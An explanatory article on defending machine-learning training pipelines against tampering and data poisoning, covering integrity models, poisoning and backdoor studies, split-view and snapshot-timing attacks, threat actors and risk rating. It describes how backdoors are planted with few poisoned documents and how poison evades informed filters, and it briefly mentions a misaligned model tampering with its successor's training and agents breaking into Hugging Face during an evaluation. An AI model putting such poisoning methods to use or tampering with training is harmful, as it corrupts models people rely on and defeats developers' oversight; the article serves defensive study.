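# Protecting Machine-Learning Training Data and Pipelines from Tampering by System Design

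## What tampering with training means, and what system design can stop

Training-pipeline security is the branch of computer security concerned with hostile or unauthorised influence on how a machine-learning model learns to behave. Programmers write the instructions that determine what ordinary software does, and a reviewer can read them, but a model learns its behaviour from examples. Anyone who can change the examples, or the programs that select and process them, can change the model, often without leaving a suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find. Some defences apply to the learning itself, such as filters that search for harmful text, training methods that resist it, and tests of the finished model. Others are architectural and control the system around the learning algorithm, including who may write to a dataset, what records accompany each file, and what a machine checks before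 it starts a training run.

The training pipeline is everything that turns collected data into a released model. For a large language model, crawlers and suppliers deliver text, and filtering programs remove duplicates, spam and unwanted material. Storage systems hold the result, sometimes for months. A cluster of machines then pretrains the model on a large general corpus and fine-tunes it (also called post-training) on smaller sets of example answers and human preferences. Evaluators test the model, and a release system copies its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to the servers that answer users. Every stage uses and produces artifacts, which are any files in the pipeline, such as datasets, scripts, packaged software environments and weights.

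Data or software has integrity if it has changed only in authorised ways. The basic tool for checking this is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash completely. Under the common SHA-256 function, for example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A manifest lists the files in a dataset or model with the hash of each. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. If a data vendor signs the manifest of a delivery, the buyer can use the vendor's public key to detect whether someone swapped a file in transit.

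Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that the text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safety guardrails. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model might write ordinary prose until a prompt contains a certain string, and then produce nonsense.

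### Changing stored data and supplying bad data

Tampering is an unauthorised change to data, code, settings or weights inside the pipeline. For example, an intruder might edit 300 rows of a fine-tuning set after reviewers have approved it. It is not tampering if an outsider publishes web pages that the crawler collects in its normal course, or if a contractor submits bad answers through the proper labelling tool, because nobody has broken an access rule and every hash matches. The model may learn the same thing either way, but tampering and bad data from permitted sources need very different defences.

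Kenneth Biba made much the same distinction in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. A direct threat is a write into a protected object. An indirect threat arises when a system uses data or procedures that a malicious party developed. He compared the two to physical threats against a person, a knife attack and poison hidden in food. An enforcement mechanism can stop a direct threat by checking only who is writing and what they are writing to. To stop an indirect threat, it needs a record, at each access, of the information's ultimate source and the path it took, which engineers now call provenance.

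A system can block tampering by rejecting unauthorised writes, or detect it when a hash no longer matches. These checks don't catch poisoned data that arrives through a legitimate channel, because nothing unauthorised happens. System design can only limit that risk by using fewer sources, capping how much each one contributes, delaying the use of data after collection, and keeping records that let an investigator find everything a supplier sent. None of these measures determines whether a particular document is harmful.

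In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane proposed the cryptographic approach as an alternative to searching for poisoned data. They describe signed manifests for datasets, training software and finished models. The party that trains the model recomputes the hashes and proceeds only if they match. They contrast this with statistical detection, which produces both false positives and false negatives. A hash comparison produces practically neither, but it shows only whether the files have changed since they were hashed. They conclude that once the hashes authenticate the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". This holds only in Biba's sense of integrity, which means consistent adherence to a standard, whatever the quality of that standard. A poisoned page that the dataset's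 creator collected and hashed in good faith passes the check at every later stage.

### Two classical integrity models, applied to a dataset

Biba's report contains several policies, of which the strict integrity policy became the best known. It gives every program and every file an integrity level. Writing I(s) for the level of a program s and I(o) for the level of a file o, the policy has two main rules:

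- s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s);
- s may write o only if I(o) ≤ I(s).

A program never reads anything less trustworthy than itself or writes to anything more trustworthy, so low-trust input cannot reach high-trust data, even through intermediate steps.

A developer might assign level 1 to a raw web crawl, level 2 to licensed text from a vendor and level 3 to a reviewed fine-tuning set. A scraping script at level 1 cannot write to the reviewed set, as intended, but the job that builds the reviewed set runs at level 3 and cannot read the crawl, which may be inconvenient. Biba's low-water mark policy relaxes the read rule by letting a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy file it has read. A training job that reads 99 files at level 3 and one at level 1 finishes at level 1, and the model it writes is also at level 1. This is sensible because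 a model can pick up a backdoor from a tiny part of its data, but it puts every model trained on open web data into the lowest class. The policy also has no ordinary procedure for raising the level of data that someone has cleaned.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model for protecting data integrity in 1987. Their paper compared military security policy, which emphasizes secrecy, with the practice of commercial firms, which worry more about fraud and error. It prompted a workshop on integrity policy at Bentley College that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The model follows bookkeeping practice. A clerk may change the ledger only by running an approved procedure that keeps the books in balance, and different people order goods and pay for them.

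In Clark and Wilson's model, protected data are "constrained data items", and only approved programs, called "transformation procedures", may change them. "Integrity verification procedures" check that the data is in a valid state. The system stores a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and it writes each change to an append-only log. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Input from outside starts as an "unconstrained data item", and a certified procedure must either convert it into protected data or reject it.

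For the fine-tuning set, the protected data are the files and their manifest. The approved procedures might be a deduplication job, a label-correction tool and an import filter, and the verification procedure recomputes hashes and checks record counts. An engineer who corrects a label in a text editor instead of the label-correction tool breaks the rules, even if the correction is right. The engineer who approves the import filter cannot run it on production data. A vendor's delivery stays outside the protected set until the filter has accepted it.

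Clark-Wilson therefore allows untrusted material to move into trusted data, which strict Biba forbids, by trusting the import procedure. If the filter accepts a poisoned document, the log records an authorised user running a certified program. The level of protection then depends on how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model and how much of that data a filter can find.

### How much poison is enough

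Researchers used to express the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger corpora were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model saw about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to make good use of the available computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text.

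The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each corpus. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger string and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each of 24 configurations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

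One hundred poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but 250 did so in every model size, with the rise in perplexity exceeding 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet was not visibly better protected. Its 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

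Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure, so a backdoor that acts subtly in particular circumstances might need more examples. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. A routine quality filter would also probably remove text with several hundred random tokens in a row.

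Banerjee and Aarne work through an example of how good a filter would have to be, using a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. They take 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each (a lower average than the 1,680 that Souly and colleagues give), so about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough if nothing removes them. If a filter catches a fraction r of the poison, an attacker who needs n tokens to reach the model must submit n / (1 − r).

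| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must submit | Poisoned tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

Using 1,680 tokens per document raises the last row to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus, which doesn't change the conclusion. A filter that misses only one poisoned document in a thousand would be exceptionally good, but an attacker could still overcome it by poisoning a few millionths of the corpus.

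The calculation makes some generous assumptions, which favour the attacker in some cases and the defender in others. It assumes that the near-constant count holds for a corpus about 385 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues used, which nobody has shown. If the required amount instead grew with the square root of corpus size, the attacker would need about 5.6 billion tokens against the 99.9% filter, or 0.0056% of the corpus. That is much more work but still a very small share. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter has no false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would discard about a trillion clean tokens. Under the near-constant count, poison would make up less than 0.03% of the discarded tokens, so a person checking them would almost never see any.

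The assumption most favorable to the defender is that the attacker does not adapt. A 99.9% catch rate describes how the filter performed on the poison used to test it. An attacker who can run drafts through the filter, or a good copy of it, can submit only those that pass, so the number of poisoned documents they need to submit drops back towards 250. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to protect the confidentiality of their filtering algorithms as well as their integrity.

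Filtering can still force an attacker to place many more documents. One person can place 250 documents on the web, but if an attacker needs 250,000 and posts them from a few accounts or domains, limits on each source could catch them without assessing their content. Separate research covers the poisoning of web datasets, and how hard it is in practice depends on which sources a crawler reads.

### Poison that informed filters pass

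In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show how far an attacker can go against a filter built with full knowledge of the attack. In their scenario, a developer fine-tunes a model on a set of example answers, ostensibly to make its replies shorter. To produce the poisoned answers, they gave a "teacher" model a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, as concisely as possible. They then used about 100 search patterns for each target to remove any answer that recognisably referred to it. A second model rated each remaining answer three times and discarded those with any detectable favourable sentiment. The answers that remained look dull, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a request to explain what an API is.

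"Student" models trained on these answers still acquired the preference, including students from a different model family than the teacher. The researchers measured the preference by asking the students 50 variants of "Name your favourite ..." and counting how often they named the target.

They then tested defences that had inside information. An AI judge that received a description of the attack, the identity of the target and sample texts flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers, depending on the target. A word-frequency test tuned on a clean version of the same dataset flagged at most 5.4%. Such tools flag a similar share of clean data by mistake. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 50% of answers after a random tenth of the data was deleted, 56% after the informed judge filtered the data, and 44% after another model paraphrased every answer. Paraphrasing worked better against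 some targets (for Ronald Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate fell from 78% to 24%), and a classifier trained on actual poisoned data eliminated the effect for one target of four, but no defence worked consistently. The filters did work against an older attack that inserts a visible trigger word, where the word-frequency test and the AI judge each removed every poisoned sample.

Like the gibberish experiment, this one was limited in scope. Draganov and colleagues planted sentiments rather than behaviors such as writing insecure code, and they tested only supervised fine-tuning on short answers. They did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything the automated judges missed. In most runs the whole dataset was poisoned. When they diluted it, the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, not their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000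 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

That last result conflicts with Souly and colleagues' finding, probably because the two involve different attackers. A rare trigger string is a distinct pattern that clean text never contradicts, so a few hundred examples can teach it to a model. A faint general preference has to compete with everything else in the set. An attacker who needs a large share of a fine-tuning set must be a major supplier of it or have access inside the company. Capping how much any one supplier or generating model may contribute would therefore weaken the attack, even if nobody recognises the poison. The cap works only if provenance records are accurate, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each synthetic sample.

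Tests on the finished model help somewhat. Direct questioning flagged something odd in every evaluation of the standard attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. It did substantially worse when Draganov and colleagues tied the preference to a trigger, using a dataset half poisoned and half clean.

### What each kind of defence leaves to the other

Even a perfect filter would inspect a dataset at one moment. If someone can edit the files between that inspection and the start of training, the filter's result no longer applies to the data the model trains on, and the training job can detect the change only by checking the files against a manifest. The filter is also software in the pipeline, so it can be attacked too. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who replace it with a less accurate version or corrupt the data used to build it, and they suggest planting known-bad samples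 to test whether it still catches them. An attacker who replaces the finished weights with poisoned weights trained separately bypasses every defence that relies on inspecting data. Signed records of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) address that attack.

System design has the opposite weakness, because it protects whatever data it lets in. Tamper-proof storage keeps a poisoned document intact like any other, and requiring two people to approve each import adds little if both read "A software intermediary." and find nothing wrong. Someone still has to study the content and the finished model. If that work, or an incident, later implicates a supplier, sound provenance records let the developer trace the supplier's files into every dataset and model that used them, and decide what to retrain.

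## Mapping the pipeline and the people who can change it

Before developers can control changes to a training pipeline, they need to know what it contains and who can alter it. They can build a map in four steps:

1. List every artifact. Start with the released weights and work backwards, noting which program made each file, from which inputs and with which settings, until only material from outside the company is left.
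2. List every store that holds a copy, including caches, staging folders and backups.
3. List every person and program that can write to each store. Take this from the systems' permission settings, because organisation charts omit a lot.
4. Mark every trust boundary, meaning a point where data or control passes between parties or machines that the developer trusts to different degrees. A vendor's upload crosses one, and so does a copy from a research machine to the training cluster.

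The third step takes the most work because people can change data indirectly, through programs. Suppose two people and one cleaning job can write to the folder that holds an approved fine-tuning set. Six engineers can edit the job's code, and four administrators can grant themselves access to anything. If these groups don't overlap, twelve people can change the set, but the folder's permissions list only two of them.

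Some items are easy to miss because they don't look like training data. A labelling queue holds examples waiting for human labels, and anyone who can reorder it can route particular examples to a particular contractor. Filter code determines what enters the corpus. Configuration files set how often the model sees each source, so editing one number can multiply the influence of a small source. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the model's answers, so editing it changes what the model learns without changing any examples. Someone who can write to an evaluation set can delete the questions that would expose a backdoor. Restoring an altered backup brings the alteration back. Administrator accounts can usually override the permissions on everything else.

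*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an open 70-billion-parameter model by a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, and it includes some less obvious examples of what belongs on a map. A cache of compiled GPU programs sat on a shared file system until crashes led the team to move it into each machine's memory. While it was shared, this executable code could have been as useful to an attacker as a dataset. Each training job also queued the next one, and the machine-learning engineers could change the software on the machines without involving the system staff. A map of that pipeline would list the queuing script as a writer and those engineers as administrators.

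### The example pipeline

Later calculations use the example of an invented developer that trains a 70-billion-parameter language model. All its figures are illustrative. The training data fill 1,048,576 files, called shards, of 100 MB each, or about 105 TB in total. Forty people can write to some part of the pipeline. The pretraining run lasts 90 days and takes 1,000,000 steps of about 7.8 seconds, each of which updates the weights once. The developer keeps a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, or 21.6 hours, for a total of 100.

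Training Apertus was similar in scale, taking 1.1 million steps on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that 4,096 GPUs could repeat the run in about 90 days. They saved a checkpoint every 250 steps because hardware failed every few hours. The example developer also saves checkpoints for restarting, in between the ones it keeps. These restart copies belong on the map because a run resumes from whatever the latest copy contains.

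The table counts each of the 40 people once, under their main job, and describes the pipeline before the developer adds any special controls.

| Stage | Writers | What a malicious writer could do | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 5 data engineers, the crawler, vendors' upload service | Add a poisoned source or replace a delivery | Perhaps nobody, unless a filter drops the text |
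| Filtering | 7 data engineers, filtering jobs | Weaken a filter or exempt one source | A colleague who reviews the code change |
| Storage | 4 administrators, the backup service | Edit shards after filtering | Nobody, unless a job recomputes the hashes |
| Pretraining | 10 research engineers, the job scheduler | Change the data mixture, the code or a restart copy | Engineers watching the training curves, if the change is crude |
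| Post-training | 9 researchers, the labelling tool, reward functions | Insert examples or alter how the system scores answers | Reviewers who sample the data before approval, but nobody afterwards |
| Evaluation | 3 evaluators, the test runner | Remove revealing tests or falsify results | Probably nobody, because the release team relies on the results |
| Release | 2 release engineers, the deployment service | Swap the approved weights for others | Whoever compares the weights with the approved copy |

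An attacker in the storage row needs very little access. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used against their largest model would fill about 1.7 MB, at four bytes per token. If 250 documents are also enough to poison a 70-billion-parameter model, an attacker with write access to a single shard could plant all of them.

### Attackers and the access they need

Outsiders need no access to post text where a crawler will find it, but they can't control whether it survives filtering or enters the final mixture. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call this a "spray and pray" operation, and they expect terrorist groups, which have little money or expertise, to rely on crude attacks like this. Outsiders can sometimes tamper with post-training too. If a developer trains on user feedback, a group of users can repeatedly elicit slanted answers and give them a thumbs-up.

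Data suppliers have a legitimate channel into the pipeline. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a paper on backdoors in AI agents, describes three ways to attack a developer who fine-tunes an agent. A supplier can provide poisoned examples, or publish a base model with a backdoor, hoping it will survive the developer's fine-tuning. An attacker can also tamper with the environment, such as a website, in which the developer's "teacher" model performs tasks to generate training examples. The developer then produces the poisoned data itself and can truthfully record itself as the source.

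An attacker who steals an employee's credentials gets whatever access that account has, and the logs record the attacker's actions under the employee's name. Nation-states are the most likely to steal credentials, and Banerjee and Aarne also expect them to recruit staff, compromise suppliers and deceive employees. In the fictional attack that opens their report, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of pretraining engineers but never edit the company's data. They study its filters and write text that will pass them, which they then post in public code repositories. A map of the pipeline should therefore record who can read the filter code as well as who can change it.

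Insiders have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. They may act from ideology, a grievance or loyalty to a foreign service. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Banerjee and Aarne pay special attention to executives because executives can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and weights, and their actions attract less scrutiny.

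Even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The paper proposes that developers give regulators the details of their insider defences in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit those details. For the same reason, a developer should restrict access to the finished map.

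AI agents with write access are the newest group. An engineer may let a coding agent edit training scripts or launch jobs under the engineer's own account, which hides the agent from anyone reading the permissions. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could tamper with its successor's training. They thought current models probably lacked the ability but might soon gain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Giving each agent its own account makes it visible on the map and lets the developer grant it less access than the engineer has.

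### Two threat lists with different emphases

Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, but consider terrorists less likely than states to succeed. They leave out criminals who want money because ransomware and theft pay better for less work. They based the ranking on motives, resources and past operations against other technologies, not on a count of attacks on training pipelines.

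OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, instead organises its list by what the attacker changes or steals. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange guide, names six:

- data poisoning, whether in storage, in transit, at the supplier or through data that a live system collects;
- direct model poisoning, which means changing the weights, or the code, settings or libraries that produce them;
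- supply-chain model poisoning, in which the developer obtains a model that someone else has already manipulated;
- leaks of training or test data;
- leaks of the model;
- leaks of source code or configuration.

The chapter is more useful for checking that the map is complete than for judging who would attack or how likely each attack is, because it mentions insiders but has little else on either question. It includes, for example, the risk that outside software libraries running inside the development environment could poison the data there, and it lists human-feedback datasets, reward functions and agent configuration among the assets to protect.

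The two sources disagree most about attacks on the weights. OWASP gives direct model poisoning its own entry alongside data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne give most direct edits a lower priority because they are easy to detect. Weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with earlier checkpoints. But a subtler attacker could briefly train a checkpoint on poisoned examples, which would leave no zeros and might barely affect the average error. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about attackers who swap in a whole poisoned model, and a careful edit to a checkpoint has much the same effect.

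OWASP describes leaked code mainly as a loss of intellectual property, whereas Banerjee and Aarne see leaked filters as a step towards poisoning. OWASP also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this offers weak protection.

### Ranking the paths

A complete map may contain hundreds of paths from a writer to the model, so the developer has to decide which to close first. That decision should depend mostly on how much access an attack through each path needs, how likely someone is to detect it, and how much harm it could do.

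OWASP's *Risk Rating Methodology*, a general scheme for software, rates each factor in an attack's likelihood on a scale from 0 to 9. An attack that needs no access scores 9, one that needs some access 7, one that needs special access 4, and one that needs full access or expensive resources 0. For detection, a system that actively looks for the attack scores 1, one with logs that someone reviews 3, one with logs that nobody reviews 8, and one with no logs 9. The full method averages eight such scores, including those for the attacker's skill and motive, to estimate likelihood. An average below 3 is low, 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. A grid then combines likelihood with harm.

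Harm from tampering with training data needs a different scale. OWASP scores damage to integrity largely by how much data is corrupted, and it gives "minimal seriously corrupt data" only 3 out of 9. Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents would fall into that class, yet they can implant a backdoor. OWASP encourages users to adapt the scales, so a developer can instead rate harm by the behaviour an attacker could instil and how much people rely on the model.

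The table applies a simplified version to the example pipeline, averaging only access and detection. The scores are illustrative judgements.

| Path | Access | Detection | Likelihood | Harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider posts pages for the crawler | 9 | 8 | 8.5, high | Medium | High |
| Contractor submits poisoned answers, which staff check | 7 | 3 | 5, medium | High | High |
| Engineer edits the approved fine-tuning set | 4 | 8 | 6, high | High | Critical |
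| Administrator replaces the finished weights | 0 | 8 | 4, medium | High | High |
| The same, with a hash check that the administrator can't disable | 0 | 1 | 0.5, low | High | Medium |

The outsider's harm score is only medium because an outsider can't target the attack precisely and later training may weaken its effect. Reviewing the storage logs would lower the engineer's detection score from 8 to 3 and the severity from critical to high.

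The averages can mislead when an attacker already has the special access a path requires, as an intelligence service would if it had recruited one of the nine post-training researchers. A developer should therefore score each path again, assuming the most capable attacker plausible for that path. OWASP also lists more mature methods, including NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30.

### Why post-training data needs strict protection

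The engineer's edit ranks highest in the table partly because of where it happens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, divides training into pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The last three make up post-training, which shapes how the model answers users and what it refuses, and they need far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two open models, which it converts at four bytes per token:

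| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion tokens (23.7 TB) | 45 billion tokens (180 GB) | 0.76% |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion tokens (32 TB) | 37.5 billion tokens (150 GB) | 0.47% |

A 180 GB set would fill 1,800 of the example pipeline's 1,048,576 shards, or 0.17%, so the developer can run checks on it that would be too slow or expensive for the whole corpus.

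A few examples can have a large effect at this stage. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples taught T5, an older language model, to treat arbitrary words as negative. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs in the Olmo 3 recipe. One hundred examples would be about 0.005% of that fine-tuning set, and one component of the set has 69 examples.

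More ambitious attacks may need a larger share of the data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examines models that covertly advance a particular person's or group's interests while appearing to work normally. The researchers poisoned 3.125% to 12.5% of their test models' training data and found that audits limited to querying a model may miss such a loyalty. Even 3.125% of a set the size of Olmo 3's would be about 66,000 examples, which again suggests that the attacker would be a major supplier or an insider.

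Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, because developers expect strangers to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff. This is their judgement, and they don't report measurements. They also note that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. Souly and colleagues add that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but say researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less than that of web poisoning.

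The set is small only compared with the pretraining corpus. At 30 seconds per example, one person would need 17,500 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work, to read 2.1 million examples. A developer can realistically hash every file and require approval for each change, but people can only read samples and the smallest components closely.

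## Taking in data from outside

Most training data starts outside the developer's control, on websites or with vendors and users. Intake is the procedure that turns this material into files the developer controls. A sound version has six steps:

1. Fetch the material once, and make every later copy from that download.
2. Record where it came from, when it arrived, and which program or account fetched it.
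3. Hash the files exactly as they arrived and sign the manifest.
4. Hold them in quarantine, a storage area that training jobs cannot read.
5. Inspect them there with filters, human sampling and comparisons with earlier deliveries. The programs that open them should run in a sandbox, because a malformed file can attack the software that reads it.
6. Admit a fixed copy with its own manifest, and treat any later correction as a new version.

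Hashing comes before inspection so that the inspection result applies to specific bytes. If a developer inspects a web page and later downloads it again for training, the two downloads may differ. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise tells organisations to verify a dataset before ingesting it and to sign it on arrival. It advises against storing suspicious data, but a developer may still want to keep rejected files in quarantine because an investigator may later need to know exactly what a source sent.

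Quarantine takes up disk space and delays the data's use. The example developer's corpus is about 105 TB. If its filters keep a tenth of what arrives, the developer takes in 1,050 TB. If that material arrives evenly over a year, a 30-day quarantine holds about 86 TB at any moment. The data is also a month older when training starts, which matters little for pretraining.

A developer who keeps only a list of addresses will also lose data even if nobody attacks. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compares 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021 and finds that about 27% of addresses turned over each year. At that rate, about 39% of the original addresses would remain after three years.

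### Listed addresses whose content changes

Some public datasets list the web addresses of files instead of containing the files. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Publishers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker can exploit the time between the publisher's download and the user's, an attack they call split-view poisoning. The attacker searches the list for expired domain names, buys a few, and serves different images from the same addresses without changing the list.

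The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Expired domains hosted 0.29% of the images in the largest LAION list and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (roughly 41,000) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because its publisher had spent almost a year collecting it and some of the domains collected early had already lapsed.

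To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each, logged the requests, and answered them all with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image-and-text model on LAION-400M after replacing some images in their own copy. An attacker here can't edit captions, so they picked addresses whose captions already contained the word they wanted, such as "apple", and replaced the images at 1,000 of them with a single unrelated image. Changing this 0.00025% of the dataset made the model misclassify the chosen image for 60% of the targets. They searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks like this and found none.

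### What a hash check stops and what it discards

To prevent this, the publisher can list a hash of each image beside its address. The downloader then hashes whatever it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. This stops later substitution completely, but only if the downloader does the check. FaceScrub, another set of faces, came with hashes, and PubFig added them in a later version, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. LAION had also published hashes for some of its lists, but these covered only the text of the address and caption, so an attacker could change the image without changing the hash.

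After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets (two from Google's Conceptual Captions series and four from LAION) began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Publishing hashes did not become standard practice, however. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without them.

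Maintainers had a reason to hesitate. Carlini and colleagues still had the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018, and in 2023 they compared them with a fresh download:

| Images in Conceptual Captions 3M | Number | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2018 dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

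The hash check would discard 1.8 million images that were still available, though the researchers found no malicious substitution among them. Websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode images, which changes the hash. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep most of these images, but attackers can craft a poisoned image that produces the expected perceptual hash. According to the researchers, LAION made its hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

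Developers who keep their own copy avoid this trade-off. The example developer checks its shards against hashes of its own download, so the check is unaffected if a website later re-encodes a picture. The loss affects people who download from somebody else's list, and it grows as the list ages.

Neither arrangement helps with content that was already bad when someone first hashed it. A maintainer who adds hashes to a three-year-old list of addresses records whatever those addresses serve that day, including images supplied by anyone who has since bought one of the domains.

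### Edits timed to a snapshot

Other datasets are periodic copies of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live pages and offers regular snapshots instead. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied, even if an editor repairs the page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, frontrunning, in which the attacker edits an article just before it is copied.

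They found the timing easy to predict. The English snapshot started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs then worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. Writing t₀ for the start of a snapshot and tᵢ for the moment it reaches article i, an attacker can estimate

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where "prev" refers to the previous snapshot. In other words, an article copied nine hours into the last snapshot will probably be copied about nine hours into the next. The predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for a similar uncertainty about when the previous copy was made, an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the right moment on average, and about 32% of reversions took longer than that.

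The researchers estimated from these figures that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they say edit limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates. The NSA repeats the 6.5% figure without that qualification. Even a tiny fraction of that rate could be enough for an attacker who needs a few hundred documents.

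Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that the attacker has to keep a bad edit in place for as long as the copying takes. If copying takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this protects about 90% of the articles (1 − 2.5/24). Random ordering works less well if the attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit. The second is to hold the snapshot before release and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make during the hold. Lengthening the hold from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

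Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In May 2025 the NSA still described the snapshots as twice-monthly and predictable, and recommended both changes. A developer can get much of the benefit of the hold without waiting for Wikipedia by quarantining each snapshot for a week, then using the public edit history to drop any edits that editors have since reversed. Harmful edits could still get through in obscure articles, in languages with few moderators, or when they are subtle enough to look correct to a human reader.

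### Bad content from the open web

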